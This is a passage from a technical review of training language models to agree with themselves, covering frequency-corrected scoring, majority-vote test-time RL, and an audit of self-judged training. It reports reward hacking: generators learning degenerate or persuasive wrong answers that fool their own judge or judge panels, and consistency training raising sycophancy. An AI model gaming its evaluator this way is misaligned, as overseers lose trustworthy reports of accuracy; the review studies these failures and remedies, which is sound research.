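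A model's generated answers and its judgments can also agree because they share a mistake. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of a generation failure, in which a model names London as the capital of France, and a verification failure, in which a model accepts London when asked. A model that did both would be consistent even though it was wrong each time.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten frontier models write examples and explanations and then judge their own work. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. Ten models is a small sample, though, and a model that approves of everything will tend to look consistent. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept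 didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models bad habits, then directly tested how training the models to agree with themselves affected those habits. The seven training methods they tested usually reduced reward hacking, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that such training tends to strengthen stable bad habits and remove brittle ones.

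So a developer has to know whether the generator or the judge is better before training them to agree. *UQ* found that models' ability to judge answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to answer them, which favours training the generator to follow the judge. But a model that answers better than another doesn't always judge better, so developers need to check this for each model and task.

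### Correct answers that are rarely said

Training the generator to follow the judge can push it to write rare expressions as often as common ones. A good judge accepts both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as correct names for the same thing, but a good generator writes the first far more often. The problem arises if training treats this difference as an inconsistency.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described a related problem in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But if the option is written "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because so little of the right answer's probability goes to that spelling. They corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer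 is:", without the question.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a follow-up to RankAlign from July 2026, use a different comparison. They ask the model for a wrong answer and see how likely it is to write the same text. Let G be the probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a correct one, and W its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. The corrected score is

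s = log G − log W

Suppose the question asks for an example of a noble gas. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | G | W | Uncorrected score, log G | Corrected score, log G − log W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.3 | 0.03 | −1.20 | 2.30 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.0001 | −6.91 | 2.30 |
| Nitrogen (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.05 | −4.61 | −1.61 |

The uncorrected score ranks nitrogen above oganesson, a noble gas that people seldom mention. The corrected score gives helium and oganesson the same value, because each one's probability as a right answer is ten times its probability as a wrong answer, and it ranks nitrogen below both.

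### The theorem behind the correction

The correction comes from a theorem about an idealised agent. The agent is unsure which answers are correct, so it assigns a probability to every possible list of correct answers. When it judges an answer, it gives it the probability V, the total probability of the lists that include it. When it generates an answer, it picks a list according to these probabilities and writes an answer from it. If asked for a wrong answer, it writes one not on the list.

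Let a be the average probability that the agent writes a particular answer as a correct one, given that the answer is on the list. Let b be the average probability that it writes the answer as a wrong one, given that it is off the list. Then

G = V × a and W = (1 − V) × b

Dividing one by the other gives the theorem, which holds whenever V is neither 0 nor 1:

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × r, where r = b / a

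If r is 1, the judge's log-odds equal the corrected score. In the example, helium and oganesson would each have a 91% chance of being correct, and nitrogen 17%.

The assumption that r is close to 1 can't be tested, because a and b are averages over beliefs that nobody can observe. Rodriguez and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a and b both mostly reflect how common an expression is. A value close to 1 looks doubtful, since most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, and any particular wrong answer should therefore have a smaller share of the probability. But a factor shared by every answer to a question cancels when training compares two of them, so the method needs only that r be roughly equal across those answers. Even this could fail if a model asked for a wrong answer usually writes something absurd. A subtle mistake would then have a very low W and an undeservedly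 high corrected score.

A language model also differs from such an agent because it has no consistent set of beliefs about which answers are correct, and developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on request.

### Training with FLORA

FLORA, short for Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment, takes two answers to the same prompt that the judge scores clearly differently. Call the one it prefers y⁺ and the other y⁻. The loss has three parts:

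loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) + λ₁ × (loss for writing correct answers) + λ₂ × (loss for giving correct verdicts)

The first part trains the generator to rank the answers as the judge does. If the judge ranks oganesson above nitrogen, the value of this part is only 0.02 with the corrected scores in the table, because the order is already right. With uncorrected scores it would be 2.40, and training would strongly push the model to mention oganesson more often.

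The other two parts are ordinary fine-tuning and apply only to answers with known labels. FLORA also uses the labels to filter the comparisons, dropping a pair if the preferred answer is labeled wrong or the other is labeled correct. The judge therefore decides only on answers without labels.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested two versions. One computes W with a prompt that asks for a wrong answer, as in the theorem. The other takes less compute and uses the probability of the answer with no prompt, which is closer to Holtzman and colleagues' correction.

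They used three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a response follows detailed instructions, such as including a minimum number of placeholders in an email; HumanEval, a set of short Python problems; and category membership. The generator columns in the table give the AUROC of the generator's corrected scores, which measures how well those scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones. The FLORA figures are for whichever version had the higher AUROC in the test, so they slightly overstate the method's performance.

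| Task and model | Generator before | Fine-tuned on labels only | RankAlign's loss | FLORA | Judge's accuracy, before and after FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 59.7% → 63.6% |
| IFEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 70.8% → 73.6% |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 94.2% | 71.4% → 88.3% |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 88.9% | 65.3% → 78.3% |
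| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 87.1% → 84.6% |
| Categories, Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5% | 82.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.9% → 87.3% |

FLORA had the best generator scores in four of the six cases and tied in another. Agreement between the generator and the judge also rose. For Gemma-2-9B on IFEval, the correlation went from 0.36 to 0.63. Unlike RankAlign's default version, FLORA did little or no harm to the judge.

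Much of the benefit comes from the correction itself and needs no training. Scoring Gemma-2-9B's answers with it raised the AUROC from 66.9% to 81.2% on categories and by more than 20 points on IFEval. The "before" column already includes this gain. Leaving the correction out of training but keeping it for the test lowered the AUROC by 6 to 7 points on IFEval and HumanEval and by less than 2 on categories.

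The results support the theorem less well. On IFEval, training with the version that follows it most closely made both models worse at ranking answers, with Gemma-2-9B falling to 60.8%. The gains came from the version that needs less compute. The test also scored every model with that version's correction, which may have put the other version at a disadvantage.

The HumanEval results need particular caution because a model could learn to recognise correct programs by their upper-case variable names. Rodriguez and colleagues changed the names to upper case in all the correct programs to make them look unusual. They describe no such change to the wrong programs, and the wrong program they print has lower-case names. Learning this cue would help explain why fine-tuning on labels alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 65.7% to 94.1%, ahead of FLORA. It could also account for some of the judge's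 improvement, which was largest on this task.

The test sets were small, with 20 prompts for IFEval, 82 problems for HumanEval and ten categories for the category task. On IFEval and the category task, the changes in the judge's accuracy are about the size of the statistical error. Rodriguez and colleagues left Gemma-2-9B out of the HumanEval test because its judge was too weak, so the results don't cover models that judge poorly.

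The candidates were fixed in advance, and other models had written those for IFEval and HumanEval. Ranking them better could help with best-of-N selection, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that the trained model's own top answer improves. A correct answer's corrected score can rise because the model becomes more likely to write it when asked for a correct answer, or less likely to write it when asked for a wrong one. The second change raises the AUROC without affecting the answers a user would see.

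## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can also train on its own outputs without judging them, using a reward that contains no information from outside the model. In one version, the model answers a question many times, and each output gets a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. Other versions reward confidence, meaning that the model assigned a high probability to what it wrote.

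*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) applies the majority vote to test questions without using their correct answers. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, draws 64 outputs per question and takes the most common final answer as the label. It then trains on 32 of those outputs with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 to outputs that match the label and 0 to the rest. Because the vote counts only final answers, a persuasive argument can't affect the label, whereas it might sway a model judging its own outputs.

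Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, an easier American contest, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers produced almost the same curve as training on the votes.

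Some of this improvement probably didn't come from better mathematical reasoning. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average output shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Outputs were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have rambled or run out of tokens on problems it could solve. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

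### Wrong labels and right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 92% of its rewards were correct even though only 37% of its majority-vote labels were. This happened because a wrong output still correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong label, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the correct answer is 204, and eight outputs give 120, 120, 45, 310, 7, 88, 512 and 204. The most common answer, 120, becomes the label. The other five wrong outputs don't match it, so they correctly get 0. Only the two rewards for 120 and the one for 204 are wrong.

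On AIME, the model's wrong answers varied widely, and its most common answer made up just 16.6% of its outputs. If that share were the same for every question, the 63% of questions with wrong labels would lead to mistaken rewards for about 10% of all outputs (0.63 × 0.166), roughly matching the 8% of rewards that were wrong.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because a validator that rejected every output would have been right about 87% of the time. The model solved only 12.9% of the questions. Such a validator would have taught the model nothing. In the example, GRPO even reinforces the wrong answer. Each output that answers 120 has an advantage of +1.73, while the correct one has −0.58, the same as the other rejected outputs. J for that question is 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Scattered errors therefore limit the harm done by a wrong label but don't make the update useful, so the useful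 updates more likely came from the questions with right labels.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that makes a model more likely to give the responses it scores highest itself. Such training can only make existing knowledge easier to reach.

A model's knowledge can be hard to extract because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose it opens a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, no continuation has a probability above 20%, so no complete solution using A has a probability above 12%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete solution has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to A, even though the most likely complete solution uses B. Computing the probability of a finished solution is easy, but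 finding the most probable one can require an enormous search.

Huang and colleagues had seven models each write 50 responses to each problem from six tasks, then chose the most probable response. This was often more accurate than taking the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses also helped. Their theory guarantees only that training finds probable responses, and whether those are correct depends on the model. For fine-tuning on selected responses, the guarantee also requires coverage, meaning the starting model must already give the best responses a reasonable probability. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses does not need coverage.

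He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the update for majority voting. If the most common answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best generator for that round gives it the probability

p′ = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the answer, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). When β is 1, each round multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The table shows how the probabilities change for an answer that starts at 0.40 and a rival that starts at 0.35.

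| Rounds | Most common answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right, and falls from 35% to 4% if the rival is right.

Real training moves the generator only part of the way in each round. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's generator. If the penalty were measured from the original generator, the probability of the most common answer would stop rising at 0.64, though for a small β such as 0.01 it would stop at almost 1. He et al. prove that the generator ends up giving only the initial majority answer, provided that this answer remains the most common and training keeps making it more probable.

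### When sharpening raises accuracy

Sharpening helps on a question only if the correct answer is already the model's most common one, though it needn't have more than half of the votes. If training on one question had no effect on the others, final accuracy on a set would equal the share of questions on which the correct answer was the most common at the start. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 40 questions out of 100. On the other 60, it is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Sharpening raises its average accuracy from 36% to 40%, but the model loses any chance of solving those 60 questions.

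More votes help only when the model is already more likely to give the correct answer than any wrong one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If each output has a 60% chance of being right, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 27% with 65 outputs and 0.6% with 255. If each has a 40% chance, the same limits apply to the chance of a right majority, so extra votes make the wrong label almost certain. A developer generally can't detect this without outside information, because the vote can be just as lopsided when the majority is wrong.

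However, training on one question also affects a model's answers to others. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model finished with a single-attempt accuracy more than 20 points above its starting majority-vote accuracy, so its majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. The proof by He and colleagues assumes this cannot happen.

Their own experiments support this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 questions, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On two others its answer went from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong. They then trained the model separately on each of six questions where its highest-reward output was usually wrong. Each time, it learned to solve two questions outside the training set, but these were the same two it had learned to answer correctly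 in the first experiment, so they were an unusually favourable test.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained with majority votes for longer and on larger problem sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 outputs per problem and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME contests, the model's peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on true answers, within statistical error. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, it matched the model trained on true answers at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy that model eventually reached.

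Then accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. The model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. Training on MATH also collapsed after more than two passes over the data.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training early, using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems to find the peak. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough.
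- They took all the labels from the starting model and kept them fixed. Accuracy was similar and training was much more stable, probably because one answer to everything no longer earns the reward.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed reward hacking and brought accuracy close to that of training on true answers to the full set. The share of votes for the leading answer was good enough to identify easy problems, so this needed no labels.

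Freezing the source of the reward doesn't always help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a generator learned to exploit a frozen confidence scorer by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the generator remained reliable for 150 steps. A frozen scorer can still be exploited because it has to assess new text, whereas a fixed label accepts only one answer.

He and colleagues compared five self-derived rewards on DAPO with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five improved accuracy at first and later reduced it, in different ways.

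| What earned the reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Next-token probabilities far from uniform (self-certainty) | Accuracy declined gradually |
| A high probability for the whole output | Outputs became very short |
| A high average log-probability per token | Outputs became repetitive |
| Low average uncertainty about the next token | Outputs became repetitive |

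The third reward favors short outputs because it multiplies token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but then the model can raise its score by repeating predictable text.

The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of outputs. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. The results also depended heavily on the starting model. With majority voting, almost all of the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were wrong by step 200, but the rewards for a version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed more than 80% accurate. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40.

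He et al. suggest using the time to collapse to choose a model for ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers, and the full training used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. Smaller batches sped up collapse but left the ranking of the models fairly stable. They also say that the test needs no true answers, but this conflicts with their definition of collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards agree with those based on true answers.

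### Small problem sets

Majority voting is safer on small training sets. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 AMC 2023 problems was stable and also improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

There are two plausible reasons. Shafayat et al. note that on a set as small as the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model's answers to each question soon agree, so every advantage is zero and training stops by itself. A large set still has questions on which the answers differ. He et al. argue that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

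In a harsher test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong but received more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC improved. The improvement is very unlikely to have come from the labels' content. Since random rewards have also improved Qwen models, gains on small sets aren't good evidence that the votes carried useful information.

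### Problems lost behind a stable average

A stable average can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem during TTRL. Across three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems that the model could solve at the start, while the model learned to solve only 0.7% of problems that it couldn't.

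The damage was worst in the weakest model. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and newly learned 0.2%, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and newly learned 0.4%, because it already solved most of the problems reliably. These comparisons understate the gains, since a problem that went from being solved half the time to every time doesn't count as learned, but the higher average still doesn't help a user who needs an answer to one of the problems the model got worse at.

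On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels. The majority answer changes often while the vote is unsettled, then stops changing once one answer takes over. Their method, TTRL-Guard, weakens updates while the vote is unsettled, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested vote becomes one-sided. Llama averaged 29.2% over four tests with TTRL-Guard, compared with 24.1% with ordinary TTRL. The method can delay the loss of a correct minority answer, but it doesn't identify which answer is correct.

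### Checking the answer instead of counting votes

He and colleagues also tested a reward that did require the model to judge. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 3 × 7 + 25. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as the reward.

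Both models reached higher accuracy than with a confidence reward, and neither showed the usual collapse. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the generator began to exploit the judge, but recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The chat-trained version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and rose past 80%. It learned with either of two judging prompts, while the base version learned with only one.

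Countdown suits this method unusually well because finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic with numbers given in the puzzle. A factual question doesn't contain what is needed to check its answer, and Song and colleagues' Sudoku results show that even an easy check can be beyond a small model. A paper by He and colleagues groups self-verification with external rewards such as compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability doesn't depend on the generator, but in this experiment the generator judged its own answers. The result supports self-judging on puzzles that a model can already check, but it is little evidence that self-judging would stay stable elsewhere.

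### A small amount of outside checking

A proof checker is independent of the model being trained. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) took the majority answer to each problem and tried to prove it in Lean, so only one answer per problem needed checking. If the proof succeeded, outputs with that answer earned the reward. The table gives average scores on nine tests, five of them in maths.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Vote plus Lean check | True answers |
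|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

A failed proof doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, so the method uses a different reward when a proof fails. This reward ignores the majority answer and favours the most common of the other answers. Suppose five outputs answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20. If the proof of 12 fails, each 15 receives about +0.11, the 20 receives −0.20 and each 12 receives almost exactly zero. This keeps the model from settling on an unproved answer, but it also penalises a correct answer that appears only once.

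The team also tried rewarding the majority answer even when the proof failed. The smallest model scored 28.26 and the largest 34.16, well below their scores with plain majority voting, and the team concludes that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse. But by their formula, this reward is identical to the one in plain majority voting. The difference must come from chance or another detail of the training, so gaps of a point or two in the table are weak evidence that one method is better.

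A model first has to translate each problem into Lean, which introduces errors. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% when a language model was the judge.

Adding true labels for some problems can also stabilise training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined majority labels with true labels for selected problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random. A true label changes nothing when the majority vote is already right, so it helps most when the model is confidently wrong.

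Even a poor outside check can help if it only influences the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses a tool-based verifier to counter this. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers this verifier approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, while discarding unapproved answers made results worse. If 10% of a model's answers are correct, but 30% of the approved ones are, an approved answer is three times as likely to be correct as an average one. Using the same verifier as a strict filter can discard the few correct answers there are.

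## An audit of a model trained on its own verdicts

An audit from July 2026 measured what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3 models solved school-level word problems from GSM8K, judged their own answers without seeing the reference answers, and trained on those verdicts. A separate program compared each final answer with the reference, and neither the generator nor the judge received the result.

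The main experiment put a 4-billion-parameter model through two rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then judged each answer by reading the question, the answer and a short working, and giving a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a pass. DPO then trained the model to prefer passing answers to failing ones on the same question. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

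After training, the wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong. The model did not get them passed with empty phrases like those that fool many separate judges.

### How far the pass rate can drift from accuracy

Let a be the generator's accuracy, T the judge's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. The answers that pass are the correct ones the judge accepts plus the wrong ones it accepts:

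pass rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the two:

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × (1 − T)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. Only the first term can make the gap positive. That term is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer, where it equals the generator's error rate, 1 − a, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a.

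After training, the judge's J was 0.06. With an accuracy of 0.20 and a pass rate of 0.94, this implies that the judge accepted about 93% of wrong answers and 99% of correct ones. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was therefore 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01, or about 0.74, up from 0.52 before training. The maximum gap at this accuracy is 0.80.

The pass rate can also be written as F + a × J, where a is the generator's accuracy. Because J is only 0.06 for this judge, the pass rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Even an improvement from 20% to 100% accuracy would raise it by only about 5 points.

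The audit repeated the experiment with other model sizes, measuring the results on 128 slightly easier problems.

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
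| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The larger models had smaller maximum gaps because they made fewer mistakes, but their judges accepted a larger share of those mistakes. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of a good judge. If a generator is right 95% of the time, the gap can't exceed 5 points even if the judge accepts everything. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a judge that tosses a coin has a gap of zero when the generator is right half the time.

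### Was the judge to blame?

To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, the researcher kept the data and algorithm the same but chose the training pairs using the known answers instead of the verdicts. Training on verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Training on known answers raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than a point, so the verdicts caused the inflation. However, the model learned little in two short rounds even from perfect labels, so the flat accuracy doesn't show that a model can't learn from its own verdicts.

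Judges other than the model's own also accepted many of its wrong answers after training, so it had learned more than its own judge's quirks. These judges scored the model's answers from before and after training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and from 76% to 92% with Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times the generator's size, accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training.

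With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, again without a gain in accuracy. It hardly changed in the other two, so a generator doesn't always find the judge's weakness, at least in runs this short.

### Why a panel of judges failed

In the run with the mildest result, requiring approval from judges of several model families gave little more protection than using the strictest judge alone. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges unanimously approved 55% of the wrong answers, while the strictest of the three approved 57% on its own. If their mistakes had been independent, the three would have unanimously approved 47%.

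The researcher's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a generator's wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. Three independent judges with that rate would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these judges do so 26% of the time because the same answers tend to fool them all. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the share that all three accept rises to 51%.

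The audit includes a general proof that a panel becomes more likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, provided that each judge does too and that one more yes vote never changes the panel's decision from yes to no. Unanimity and majority voting both meet the second condition. A generator that makes its wrong answers plausible enough to convince every judge will therefore also defeat the panel.

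The proof does not rule out that a panel can help before the generator has trained against it. On programs written by an untrained model, the best single judge accepted 25.7% of the wrong ones, while a unanimous panel accepted 16.4%. But when the panel supplied the training reward on the maths problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

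### Making the judge answer first

The judge's original instructions told it to solve the problem independently. The researcher added an instruction to recompute the answer and reject the candidate answer when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a 128-problem test. The next version required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the candidate throughout.

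A stricter version hid the candidate answer from the judge while it worked. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.96. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the method raised J from 0.08 to 0.91.

The hidden-candidate version comes with a bound. The judge can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

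The judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often give different answers. In effect, the judge checks solutions against its own answers, so the method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. It also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice.

Another weakness is that the bound must use the judge's accuracy on problems the generator gets wrong. If both solve 93% of problems and fail on the same 7%, the ceiling on those failures is 100%, and the bound gives no protection. In the audit, the judge and generator were the same model, but the judge was a far better solver because the generator had to answer with its reasoning mode off.

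The researcher attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer before using the candidate. Extra computation may account for part of it, because the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the independent solver in the Gemma experiment had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048.

When the hidden-candidate verdict was the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The remedy prevented reward hacking in these runs but did not improve the generator's accuracy.

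In a test without training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the judge was also Qwen3-1.7B, a weak solver of these problems, the gap between its approval and the true pass rate on unit tests grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with sixteen. The selected programs passed only slightly more often, 29% of the time instead of 27%. Requiring this judge to commit to its own solution before judging widened the gap to 64 points. The same requirement reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23.

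One researcher did the audit, using models of no more than 14 billion parameters and very short training runs. Its largest gaps also depended on deliberately suppressing the generator's reasoning, and were much smaller when the generator could reason. This follows from the identity, since a model that solves 93% of the problems can't have a gap above 7 points. But the gap was still large on the programming test, which allowed reasoning, so the danger is greatest wherever a model often fails, whatever the cause.

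### Early gains and a late collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports much better initial results with a similar reward. The generator, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. The same model then read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on known answers.

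*RLSR* and the Countdown experiment also reported real gains from a model's own verdicts, so the audit's flat accuracy is not the rule. The generators in the two GSM8K studies had very different room to improve. Training with known answers brought Rentschler and Roberts's model to over 90%, but added only 3 points in the audit. Rentschler and Roberts's reward probably drew out an ability that their base model already had.

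When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, or included the assertion that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the reward over four models, three of them frozen and from other families, smoothed it but didn't prevent the collapse.

A few known answers did prevent it. The researchers included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

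The reward is a log probability, which may also explain how so few answers could be enough. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a formulaic wrong solution and 0.95 for a correct one. The wrong solution's reward is then higher by 0.04. If the evaluator is given the true answer, it might assign 0.001 to the wrong solution and 0.99 to the correct one, making the correct solution's reward higher by 6.9. One such comparison outweighs more than 150 of the misleading ones. With the planted word "python", where rewards were all or nothing, preventing collapse took a correct verifier on every second step.

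Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between an evaluator that changed with the generator and a frozen copy. Sharing weights mattered much more in Zhu, Jiang and colleagues' *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts about the safety of its answers, treating GPT-5's verdicts as correct. First they reversed some of the model's correct verdicts, so that only 72.1% agreed with GPT-5, and made one training update. After that update, answer quality fell a further 12.8 points by the third round when the judge changed with the generator, but only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. When initial agreement was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

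The two results are compatible if a changing judge does little harm while its verdicts are mostly right, but worsens the problem once training has started to go wrong. Freezing the judge does not always prevent a decline, though. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, accuracy also peaked and then fell with some frozen evaluators from other model families.

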